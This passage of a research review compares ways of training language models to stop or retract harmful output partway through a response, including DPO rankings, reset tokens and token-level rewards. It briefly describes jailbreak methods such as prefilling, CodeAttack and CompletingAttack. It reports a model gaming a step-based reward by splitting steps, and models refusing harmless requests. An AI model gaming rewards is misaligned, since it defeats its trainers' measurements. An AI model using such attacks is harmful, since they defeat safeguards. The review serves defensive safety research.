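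Yuan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less likely, especially when the shared ending was longer. They also proved, in a simplified model where the responses differ by one token in the middle, that a DPO step makes the preferred token more likely and the identical tokens after it less likely, while the probabilities of earlier tokens stay the same.

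Two recoveries in C2-Syn start at different points but may continue with similar words. By analogy, training should make the first word of the earlier recovery more likely, but could make the refusal that follows less likely. A model might then write "However" and continue the harmful answer. The gains on C2-Eval suggest this was uncommon, but Xu and colleagues do not report how the likelihood of the recoveries changed.

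Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a case where the effect made models much less likely to refuse unsafe requests. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse such requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the preferred one. Training moved probability away from the refusals and towards compliance, and the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's internal representations prevented this.

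In ten of C2-Syn's 15 pairs, both responses end safely, as in the pairs that caused the damage. However, the rejected response in all ten contains more harmful text than the preferred one, so training against it also penalizes harm. This probably explains why C2-Syn did not cause the same damage. A finer ranking, with recoveries only a few tokens apart, would be more similar to the damaging pairs.

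Weighting the tokens differently might help. *GAW-PO* (2026) changes DPO so that the largest weights tend to fall near the point where the rejected response goes wrong, with smaller weights on the error's consequences and on correct content. Applied to C2-Syn, this could concentrate the penalty on the first harmful words after the earlier cut and penalize the late recovery much less. Its effect on recovery is unknown, since its published examples involve problems such as formatting errors and invented drug combinations.

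### An outside test and later rankings

In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on C2-Syn as a comparison for their own method. They prefilled its responses with harmful openings and measured how often it produced harmful output on three standard sets of requests. Here, "ordinary DPO" means DPO on standard pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and "backtracking" means training a model to write a reset marker after a bad start and begin again.

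| Further training | AdvBench (%) | HarmBench (%) | StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 57.5 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.2 | 58.8 | 60.1 |
| C2-Syn | 59.6 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.4 | 21.3 | 0.3 |

C2-Syn did barely better than ordinary DPO, even though it is meant to teach recovery from a harmful opening. Part of the reason may be that the model, Llama3-Instruct, already recovered 96 per cent of the time on C2-Eval, so more practice with that kind of text may have taught it little. The researchers also had less reason to tune C2-Syn than their own method.

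In this test, C2-Syn also kept AutoDAN's success rate on AdvBench at zero, whereas ordinary DPO raised it to 80 per cent. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, the share of appropriate responses rose from 88.5 to 94.0 per cent, but the MT-Bench score fell from 83.3 to 76.6 out of 100.

ERPO trains a model to reason about a request's safety before answering. Its preference data ranks correct reasoning from the start above reasoning that begins wrongly and then corrects itself, and ranks both above reasoning that stays wrong, but it does not rank early corrections above late ones. The trained Llama3-8B-Instruct produced no harmful output after the AdvBench openings, but it had already reached zero in the fine-tuning stage, before the preference stage. On HarmBench, the preference stage lowered its rate of harmful output only from 8.8 to 7.5 per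 cent. The rate fell further for the base Llama3-8B, from 18.8 to 3.8 per cent, but the preference stage also included pairs that taught helpfulness and brevity.

More recent work on reasoning models has mostly ranked responses by whether they recognize the danger. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) ranks four types of response by whether the final answer is safe and whether the response contains a marked safety analysis. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (2026) finds steps where the model starts to comply, replaces them with a sentence that recognizes the danger, and builds preference pairs from the results. If the two traces in a pair are identical up to the replaced step, training acts only on that step and what follows it. The paper reports that harmfulness fell by over 30 per cent in relative terms, but it does not attribute this to earlier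 recovery. There seems to be no published successor to C2-Syn that ranks several recovery points against one another.

### Separating the ranking from the examples

Xu and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the six pairs that rank one recovery above another, but how it would differ can be predicted from the pair count. Without those six pairs, each recovery wins only its pair with the full harmful response and loses only its pair with the safe response. $R$ is 0 and $H$ is 5 at every cut, so at $p$ = 0.03 the first update pushes towards recovery by 0.15 at all four cuts. Adding the six pairs changes this to +3.15 at the first cut and −2.76 at the last.

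If the timing pairs have a lasting effect of this kind, a model trained on all 15 pairs should recover more often than the nine-pair model after short harmful prefixes and less often after long ones. If training mainly teaches a general habit of recovering, the two models should perform about equally. Both would need the same number of updates, so that the larger dataset doesn't also mean more training. A third model, trained with the six timing pairs reversed, would show whether any difference comes from the order within those pairs or only from the additional comparisons.

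Training a model only to imitate the recoveries, with no rejected responses, would also help. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) includes this kind of training, in which the model learns to refuse after a harmful prefix of random length. All lengths up to a limit are equally likely, so the data does not favor recovery at any particular point.

The test should measure how much harmful text each model writes before it recovers, because a higher recovery rate within 32 tokens does not by itself mean earlier recovery. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) reports a similar measure, the position of the first self-reflection, for a model trained with reinforcement learning. After a prefilled harmful start, 68.9 per cent of first self-reflections came after the first quarter of the model's generated reasoning, and 12.0 per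 cent came in the final quarter. Training a model to prefer earlier recovery should, if it works, shift this distribution towards the start.

These measurements must come from text that the models generate freely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make small Portuguese-language models refuse harmful requests with DPO. It warns that DPO can fit its training pairs perfectly without changing the model's behavior.

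## Experiments that teach recovery from examples

C2-Syn combines a preference for earlier recovery with many examples of recovery. Several other experiments use only examples, training a model on what should come after some harmful text without favoring earlier recovery.

### Refusals that follow a harmful prefix

A model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by giving its first token a probability near zero, while still being almost certain to write the rest if that token appears. To train the later tokens, Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to continue with the refusal, using the loss

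$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The second term covers ordinary requests $x'$, paired with the model's own original answers $y'$ so that it keeps its usual behavior. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.2. In half of the safety examples $k$ is 0, which makes them plain refusals. In the other half, $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The harmful prefix serves only as context, so the model isn't trained to write it. A refusal after 90 harmful tokens counts as much as one after five.

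The original model produced harmful output 42 to 57 per cent of the time after harmful prefixes of 5 to 40 tokens, while the retrained model did so 3 to 5 per cent of the time. Retraining also lowered the success rate of GCG, the attack that adds an optimized string to the request, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on one set of requests and from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on another. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

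Such a small number of examples can have a large effect partly because imitation trains the model directly on a written recovery, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward a recovery after the model produces one. When the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the average update towards that word is about a hundred times stronger with imitation than with reinforcement learning.

The skill the model learns is fairly specific to the training examples, though. Lyu and colleagues compared their own training, which inserts harmful text somewhere inside a refusal, with a version of Qi and colleagues' training. Both used 50-token harmful passages. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse after harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

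| Training examples | Harm at the start, 25 → 100 tokens (%) | Harm inside a refusal, 25 → 100 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 → 84.3 | 76.6 → 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 → 20.9 | 18.4 → 34.3 |
| Refusals after harm inserted in a refusal | 6.5 → 21.2 | 2.7 → 5.9 |

Training on harmful openings helped much less when the harm came later in the response, even though the model had already begun to refuse by then. Training on insertions closed that gap. The insertion examples were also harder, because for each one Lyu and colleagues tried 32 insertion points and trained on the one where the model most strongly favored continuing the harm. That difficulty may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the two methods did about equally well on harmful openings.

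### A refusal at every position

Cutting each harmful answer once trains only one switch per example. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train a switch at every token. Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), has the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\right]$$

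The first part uses the same idea as before, with the cut at a random point anywhere in the harmful answer. The second part trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability as the next word at every position in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore contains 200 switches, all weighted equally. This part resembles Young's recovery penalty without the discount, except that it uses the logarithm of the recovery probability and so pushes hardest where recovery is least likely.

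The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral models on 60,000 general instructions and 3,000 harmful requests, then tried six attacks on them. Two of the attacks suit the method particularly well. CompletingAttack removes the conversation formatting and rewrites the request as a statement, so the model treats it as text to complete. CodeAttack hides the request in a program, and the harmful question emerges only as the model fills in the code. The table gives human-judged success rates for four of the attacks on Llama 3 70B.

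| Training | CompletingAttack (%) | CodeAttack (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| DPO on the same safety data | 85.0 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| Refusal after one harmful prefix | 25.0 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 |
| "Sorry" at every position | 5.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Both parts of DeRTa | 4.0 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 2.0 |

DPO used the same harmful answers but did little against most of the attacks. Its training pairs each contain a refusal and a harmful answer that differ from the first word, so they include no examples of switching from a harmful answer to a refusal. Single-prefix training worked well against CompletingAttack but not at all against CodeAttack. Training at every position worked against both.

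The comparison doesn't show that *every* position matters, because the second part of the loss also contains far more switches. Training on, say, 50 random cuts of each harmful answer might do as well, but Yuan and colleagues did not test that. The method also made the 70B model refuse many more harmless requests that look dangerous.

DeRTa changed where refusals occur. The official chat version of Llama 3 70B refused within its first five tokens on 441 of 800 attack prompts, and later than that on only two. With training at every position, 22.3 per cent of responses contained a refusal word after the thirtieth token. To check whether these refusals came too late, Yuan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained any harmful step, even if a refusal followed. This raised the average success rate over the six attacks only from 8.8 to 9.5 per cent, so the model had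 nearly always stopped before giving anything useful.

### Starting the response again

If a model refuses halfway through a response, the harmful opening remains. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token that a model can write to abandon its response and start a new one. The software returns only the text after the token to the user. The abandoned text stays in the model's context, which may help the model avoid repeating the mistake.

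To build a training example, they took a request with a safe and an unsafe response and cut the unsafe one at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated the fragment as unsafe. The aim was for the model to reset soon after the harm began, but not before there was anything to recognize. The first stage of training imitates the reset and the safe response:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reset}, r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\right]$$

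The training loss excludes the unsafe fragment, as in the methods above, so the model learns to reset after harmful text without learning to write it.

The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the preferred output is an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe response, and the rejected output is the full unsafe response. In the second, the preferred output is a safe response, and the rejected output is a fragment of that response followed by a reset and an unsafe response. Neither kind compares an early reset with a late one.

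The second stage, DPO, was essential. After imitation alone, Llama 3 8B reset 66.7 per cent of the time when the researchers prefilled a harmful opening, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when responding to ordinary harmful requests. After DPO, these rates rose to 98.9 and 49.9 per cent. The table compares models with and without reset training, after both stages.

| Harmful responses (%) | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
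|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without an attack | 5.2 → 1.5 | 10.8 → 6.1 |
| Prefilled harmful opening | 85.0 → 2.6 | 50.4 → 11.6 |
| GCG | 62.5 → 16.5 | 77.0 → 32.0 |
| GCG adapted to suppress resets | 73.0 → 21.0 | 82.0 → 27.5 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 → 37.0 | 82.0 → 60.0 |

The model's reset rate was 49.9 per cent, but its counterpart without resets gave harmful answers only 5.2 per cent of the time, so most of the resets probably followed text that was already safe. In one example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again at greater length. The preference pairs penalize a reset only when it leads to an unsafe response, so the model can reset unnecessarily without penalty as long as it then writes something safe. Zhang and colleagues mention that pairs could also penalize resetting from one safe response to another, but they did not try this.

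### Deleting only the harmful passage

Resetting makes little sense if a model has written three pages of good code and one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model to go back only as far as the problem. The model writes a backtrack marker, repeats the harmful passage word for word, writes a replace marker and gives a safe version. It can then continue the response.

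A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote the training data, which consists of 128,000 questions and answers with harmful sentences placed in otherwise normal text, along with corrections. Some of the harm is very mild. One example corrects "He is smart and confident", said of a good leader, to "They are smart and confident."

The tests covered only prefilling attacks. On 300 standard harmful requests with the start of a harmful response already filled in, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of up to nine billion parameters produced harmful output 61 to 77 per cent of the time before BSAFE training and 5 to 6.3 per cent after it. On the paper's own test of 100 responses that turn harmful partway through, Gemma 2 9B produced harmful output 52 per cent of the time before training, 45 per cent with resetting and 9 per cent with BSAFE.

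The comparison with resetting is weak evidence. The test examples follow the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, while reset training normally uses requests the model should refuse. The paper also attributes the reset method in this test to Qi and colleagues, whose training has no reset token, so it is unclear what the model with the 45 per cent result was trained on.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, found two problems with BSAFE. Repeating the harmful passage wastes time, and the generated training data made answers worse: in a comparison on real chatbot requests, a model trained on it won only 28.2 per cent of the time against an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Their method, RLBF, replaces the repetition with a command to delete the last $X$ tokens. Its training data, called BSAFE+, starts from good answers by the model itself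 and inserts a harmful passage into each. The original text then supplies the correct continuation, and the win rate recovers to 49.4 per cent. (As printed, the formula for the training input leaves out the inserted passage, which would teach the model to delete harmless text. This is presumably a slip.)

After this imitation stage, RLBF uses GRPO on responses that the model writes itself. Another language model, the critic, looks for violations and gives one reward at the end:

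| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote no violation and deleted nothing | +1.0 |
| Wrote a violation and left it | −1.0 |
| Deleted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

A model gets the same reward whether it deletes fifty harmful tokens, deletes five, or writes none. The rewards do favor deletion under uncertainty. If the model can always continue well afterwards, deleting a passage has a higher expected reward than keeping it whenever the chance that it is a violation exceeds three in seven, or about 43 per cent.

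The results below are ranges across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In the first test, the researchers inserted harmful text in the middle of a response. In the second, they gave the models harmful requests without inserting any text.

| Training | Inserted harmful text (%) | Harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68–81 | 24–28 |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72 | 22–25 |
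| Backtracking examples only (BSAFE+) | 3–6 | 14–17 |
| Examples and reinforcement learning (RLBF) | 3–7 | 1–2 |

Examples were enough when the researchers supplied the harmful text, and reinforcement learning added nothing. But reinforcement learning made a large difference when the models had to catch harm in their own writing. The reset experiments show a similar pattern, since Llama 3 learned by imitation to reset after somebody else's harmful opening but almost never reset after its own. In both cases, a second stage of training closed most of the gap. The reset method's second stage was DPO on existing responses, so training on the model's own output can't be the only remedy.

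RLBF works mainly by teaching models to retract harmful output rather than avoid it. When the researchers blocked the backtracking commands in one model, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1 to 18 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. The method also worked with a less accurate critic. When the critic was right 82 per cent of the time instead of 98, the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests was still only 2 to 4 per cent.

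The GCG results are harder to interpret. Sel and colleagues report that the attack succeeds on AdvBench 4.7 per cent of the time with RLBF and 65.6 per cent of the time against the instruction-tuned baseline. But that baseline figure and three others in the same comparison are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not among the models trained with RLBF. The reported improvement may therefore come from comparing different models.

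### What users see, wait for and lose

The safety figures for resetting and RLBF cover only the text that remains after deletion. Users may also see the deleted text, depending on how the service delivers the response.

| | Stop and refuse | Reset | Delete a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text the user can read | All of it | None, if the service waits before showing text | None, if the buffer is long enough |
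| Delay | None | About one second on harmful requests | The length of the buffer |
| Good text lost | Whatever would have followed | Everything before the reset | Only what the passage contains |

Most chatbots show text as the model writes it, so a user may read or copy a harmful opening before a reset removes it from the screen. To prevent this, a service has to hold text back. RLBF does so with a small buffer, which works only if the model detects the harm before the text leaves the buffer. With a 20-token buffer, a user would see the first 30 tokens of a harmful passage that the model deletes after 50. Early detection therefore matters for methods that delete text, even though none of them rewards it. Neither deletion nor buffering protects against someone who runs the model on their own computer, where the output includes the discarded text.

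Resetting causes a modest delay. In tests on harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 took an extra second on average to produce the first token of its final response, and the rate of useful text fell by about 12 per cent. Slightly lowering the probability of the reset token removed most of this slowdown while keeping a similar level of safety. On ordinary requests the model rarely reset, and the rate of useful text hardly changed. BSAFE is slower to make a correction because it has to write the harmful passage twice. RLBF uses about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

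How much the lost text matters depends on the request. If a user asks for an email to steal a colleague's password, none of the text is worth keeping, so stopping or resetting is fine. Deletion is more useful when the request is legitimate and the harm is incidental, as with the offensive comment in the code.

### Coverage and the timing of recovery

All these methods change the positions from which a model learns to recover, but none trains it to prefer earlier recovery over later recovery. Their results are therefore evidence about the coverage of those positions, not about reward timing. They also weaken the case for crediting C2-Syn's gains to its ranking, since examples without any ranking produced gains at least as large. In the outside test by Feng and colleagues, reset training also did far better than C2-Syn after harmful openings.

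The most direct evidence on coverage comes from reasoning models. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a safety classifier over a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. When the classifier flags two tokens in a row as unsafe, they cut the reasoning at the first one and store the fragment. The model later continues from that fragment and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, not a refusal. Otherwise it gets 0. Despite its name, the method doesn't use a reset token or delete any text.

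They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from the request alone, and with RECAP, the method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, which starts some responses from another model's unsafe reasoning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark.

| Where training starts | DS-Qwen-7B | DS-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
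|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 70.5 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| Another model's unsafe reasoning (RECAP) | 74.9 | 93.0 | 80.2 |
| The model's own unsafe reasoning | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 |

For two of the three models, starting from their own mistakes helped much more than starting from another model's. The gap was also large on a harder test, in which the prefilled reasoning makes a harmful request look more and more innocent. DS-Llama-8B gave safe answers on this test 37 per cent of the time when trained from its own mistakes, compared with 10.5 per cent when trained with RECAP and 1 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

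*Self-ReSET* uses fresh requests only when it has no stored fragments left, so its models probably spend more of their training on harmful requests, which may explain part of their advantage. The fragments also end where the harm begins, which gives the models practice at recovering early. But the reward is the same whether a model recovers in the next sentence or just before its answer.

Better coverage can still make recovery earlier. Suppose a model has the same chance $q$ of starting to recover at every token after a harmful prefix. On average it writes $(1-q)/q$ more tokens before recovering, which is 99 when $q$ is 0.01 and one when $q$ is 0.5. Training that raises $q$ everywhere therefore shortens the harmful text even if it doesn't reward earlier recovery, which is a plausible reason why DeRTa's late refusals mostly came before any harmful step. A higher $q$ also leaves less harmful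 text for a timing reward to remove. If coverage has already raised $q$ to 0.5, a timing reward could remove at most one token on average, but at 0.05 it could remove up to 19. None of these experiments measured how many harmful tokens the trained models wrote before recovering, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

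## Experiments that score individual tokens or steps

Besides giving a model examples of recovery to imitate, developers can score parts of a response separately, so that training penalizes the harmful words but not the refusal that follows them. These scores can come from labels on individual tokens, an algorithm that divides a final score among the tokens, or a judge that grades each intermediate step.

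### Labels on individual tokens

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a harmful or harmless label on every token. They first tried two labelling methods and rejected both after checking the results by hand. One marked a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it gave the token very different probabilities. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless, and marked the deleted words as harmful.

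In the chosen method, a language model labels each sentence as harmful or harmless, and grammatical tagging then picks out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful ones. Those words count as harmful and all others as harmless, so the word labels add little to the sentence labels. For example, if a phishing guide contains "Send the email on a Monday morning" and the model labels that sentence harmful, "email" and "morning" both become harmful words.

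A classifier trained on the chosen method's word labels scored 97.9 out of 100, compared with 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for probability differences. But the test measured how well the classifiers judged whole responses, so it doesn't show that the word labels are correct.

They then used a FineHarm classifier to supply token scores for safety training. The classifier gave each token of a rejected response a score $c_t$ for how harmful it was, and a modified version of DPO used these scores as weights:

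$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(s(y_w) - \beta\sum_t c_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right)\right]$$

If every $c_t$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. Lower scores for harmless words in the rejected response limit how much training reduces their probability. The researchers trained an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B with each method on PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (least harmful).

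| Type of harm | Before training | DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Pornographic | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Insult | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Token weighting did better than DPO in five of these seven categories, but only the gain on emotional harm was large. On physical harm it did no better than the untrained model, and on crime and privacy both methods left the model close to the worst possible score. Token weighting scored slightly lower than DPO on helpfulness, with 5.42 against 5.61 on MT-Bench.

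The samples also look very small. Most averages are exact tenths, which suggests about ten responses per category, so six changed responses could account for the whole gain on emotional harm. The two runs also used different values of $\beta$, 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for the weighted version. Because the weights reduce the overall penalty on rejected responses, the benefit might not depend on which tokens the classifier picked. A control run that gave every rejected token the same reduced weight would test this.

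The experiment did not measure recovery, but the loss suggests what would happen if it were applied to C2-Syn's ranked recoveries. Suppose the classifier gives harmful tokens a weight $c_t$ of 0.9 and the words of a refusal 0.05. When a late recovery is ranked below an earlier one, its refusal would then get only a twentieth of the usual penalty, which would largely fix the problem with C2-Syn's late recoveries. But the updates to the harmful opening that both responses share would no longer cancel, because the preferred response pushes each shared token up with a weight of 1, while the rejected response pushes it down with a weight of only $c_t$. Training would therefore make the opening slightly more likely, unless developers left it out of the loss.

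### Dividing a final score among the tokens

Token labels are expensive to make, so *RED*, the method of Li and colleagues that rewards each token by the change in a reward model's score, does without them. A reward model normally converts its internal state at the last token into a score for the response. *RED* applies the same conversion at every token and takes the differences:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

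Suppose a reward model scores the password request alone at 0, the request plus "Sure, here's a draft" at −0.6, and the request plus the full response, which ends in a refusal, at 0.1. *RED* then gives the opening a reward of −0.6 and the refusal a reward of +0.7. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone, so *RED* is a form of shaping and favors an earlier refusal only if the reward model already gives it a higher final score.

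Scores for unfinished text are the weak point of these experiments because reward models usually learn from complete responses. A reward model might score a harmful opening low because it reads like an incomplete answer, or high because it sounds cooperative.

The safety experiment used two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. In the table, "fixed" means that the two scores had constant weights, and "adjusted" means that the algorithm changed the weight on harm during training. The figures are the percentage of responses rated safe.

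| Model and algorithm | Final score only (%) | With *RED* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, PPO, fixed | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA, PPO, adjusted | 67.2 | 67.3 |
| LLaMA, RLOO, fixed | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| LLaMA3, PPO, fixed | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA3, PPO, adjusted | 51.6 | 57.3 |

With PPO, *RED* raised the safe rate by 5 to 7 points in three of four comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. With RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others and has no value model, the safe rate fell by 7 points while the model's helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27. If RLOO had used only total scores, the constant that *RED* adds would have cancelled out, as it does in GRPO, so the drop must come from how the implementation credited individual tokens or from chance differences between runs.

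Li and colleagues also tested how much the exact placement of the reward matters. They added random noise to the token rewards on general questions and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. *RED* still did better than a single final score, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens. This suggests that the method can tolerate small errors in the token scores, although the test did not involve harmful requests.

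### Judging intermediate steps

Process reward models grade each step a model takes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use them in mathematics, code, robotics and agents. The work on mathematics includes a warning for anyone who wants to reward a model for the safe part of a response.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Save the Good Prefix* that wrong solutions often begin well. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. They used a process reward model only to find the first wrong step. Every token of a correct solution received a value of 1, every token before the first error in a wrong solution received 0.5, and the rest received 0. The algorithm subtracted the group's average from these values to get the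 advantages.

The model exploited this by splitting a long step that contained an error into many short ones. It could do so because the scoring software recognized steps by the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. All the short steps except the last were correct and earned the reward. In one example, a model trained this way took 26 steps to solve an algebra problem that another model solved in four.

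To discourage this, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last part of the correct prefix, leaving out as many tokens as the question contained. Extra steps just before an error then received no reward, and the number of steps fell substantially. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 33.7 per cent accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO, 34.4 per cent when training rewarded the whole correct prefix and 35.4 per cent with the trimmed version.

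The counterpart in safety would be a reward for everything before the first harmful sentence. No experiment here tested one, but by analogy a model could earn more by opening with warnings and background before giving the harmful instructions. Li, Sheng and colleagues quote one such response, which explains why poaching is illegal and damaging, then offers a step-by-step guide "for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity". Such padding would move the harm later without removing any of it. Leaving the last few safe sentences unrewarded might reduce the incentive, but a long enough preamble would still earn extra reward. Penalizing harmful sentences instead would remove the reward for padding, though a model could then put all the harm into one very long sentence.

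An ordinary process reward model is also a poor fit for harmful requests, because it rewards steps that make progress towards an answer. Some recent safety methods therefore judge more than progress:

- *AURA* (2025) trains a process reward model that scores each reasoning step separately on two types of error, one of which is a break in the logical progression of the steps.
- *SafeGRPO* (2025) is for models that handle images as well as text. The model assesses the safety of the image, the text and the combination in tagged sections, and fixed rules reward this reasoning alongside the final answer.
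- *Saffron-1* (2025) uses safety scores to choose among candidate next tokens while a model is generating, so it doesn't train the model to stop. A conventional process reward model has to run once for every candidate, and the method's main contribution is to reduce that cost.

Zhou and colleagues likewise reward both safety-aware reasoning and safe answers. Process rewards for single tokens or sentences are less developed. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), another method for models that handle images, leaves them to future work.

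### Whether unfinished text can be harmful

All of these methods need a way to judge text before it is complete. In the poaching response, "However" leads from the warning into the guide, but in C2-Syn it begins recoveries such as "However, I cannot provide". No single label for the word could be right in both cases, and even the words before it may not show which label is right.

One solution, used in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), is to score a prefix by the expected harm of its plausible continuations. This is the same quantity as Young's conditional expected harm. The score gives every token a meaningful value, even in the middle of a sentence. It also avoids copying the response's final label to every token, which would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever harm came later.

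But the score depends on which model writes the continuations. If a compliant model turns "Sure, here's a draft" into a phishing email 90 per cent of the time, the prefix scores 0.9. If recovery training brings that down to 50 per cent, the same prefix scores 0.5. A developer who used these scores as rewards would have to keep updating them as the model learned to recover.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a forecast with a judgement of the text so far to find the token where a response becomes unsafe. Several models continue the response from each token, and at least 85 per cent of the continuations must be unsafe or controversial. This test alone would overstate the risk, because some models produce harmful continuations even from a harmless prefix. Another model therefore reads only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next,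 and must also find it unsafe.

The first token that passes both tests marks the boundary, and every token after it gets the response's overall label. This labeling is reasonable for a filter, which would stop the response at the boundary. As a training reward, it would work like a first-harm scorer, because a refusal after the boundary would get the same unsafe label as more harmful text.

People also find single tokens hard to label. The Qwen team reports low agreement between annotators on individual tokens, so for testing it asked them to find the first unsafe *sentence* instead. In 86 per cent of 813 responses, the first token that the team's classifier flagged fell within that sentence. Reasoning traces were harder for the classifier, which caught unsafe content within 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time.

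The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes a manual inspection of FineHarm that found substantial noise in the token labels. It argues that single tokens often have no stable label because harm depends on how words combine. The report's own test set labels the response up to the end of each sentence and records the first sentence at which the text so far becomes unsafe. This seems the most defensible unit for now, although it can't show which word within a sentence made the text harmful.

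### How label errors move the stopping point

Unlike errors in *RED*'s token scores, errors in token labels affect a response's total reward, so they can change which response is best.

If a label marks the start of harm 15 tokens late, a penalty on labelled tokens creates no incentive for the model to stop before the label. If the label comes too early, the penalty falls on harmless words, and the model may learn to cut off harmless answers that begin the same way.

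In mathematics, Liu and colleagues consider a label that places the first error too early benign, because every step that earns the reward is still correct. They therefore chose a strict threshold for their process reward model. On a benchmark of wrong solutions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut late labels from 14.6 to 7.3 per cent and increased early ones from 11.2 to 25.0 per cent. But they ran the model only on solutions that had already failed, so it could not mislabel a correct solution. A harm classifier that scores every response can mislabel harmless ones. Developers could guard against this by locating the start of harm only in responses that a separate judge has already found harmful.

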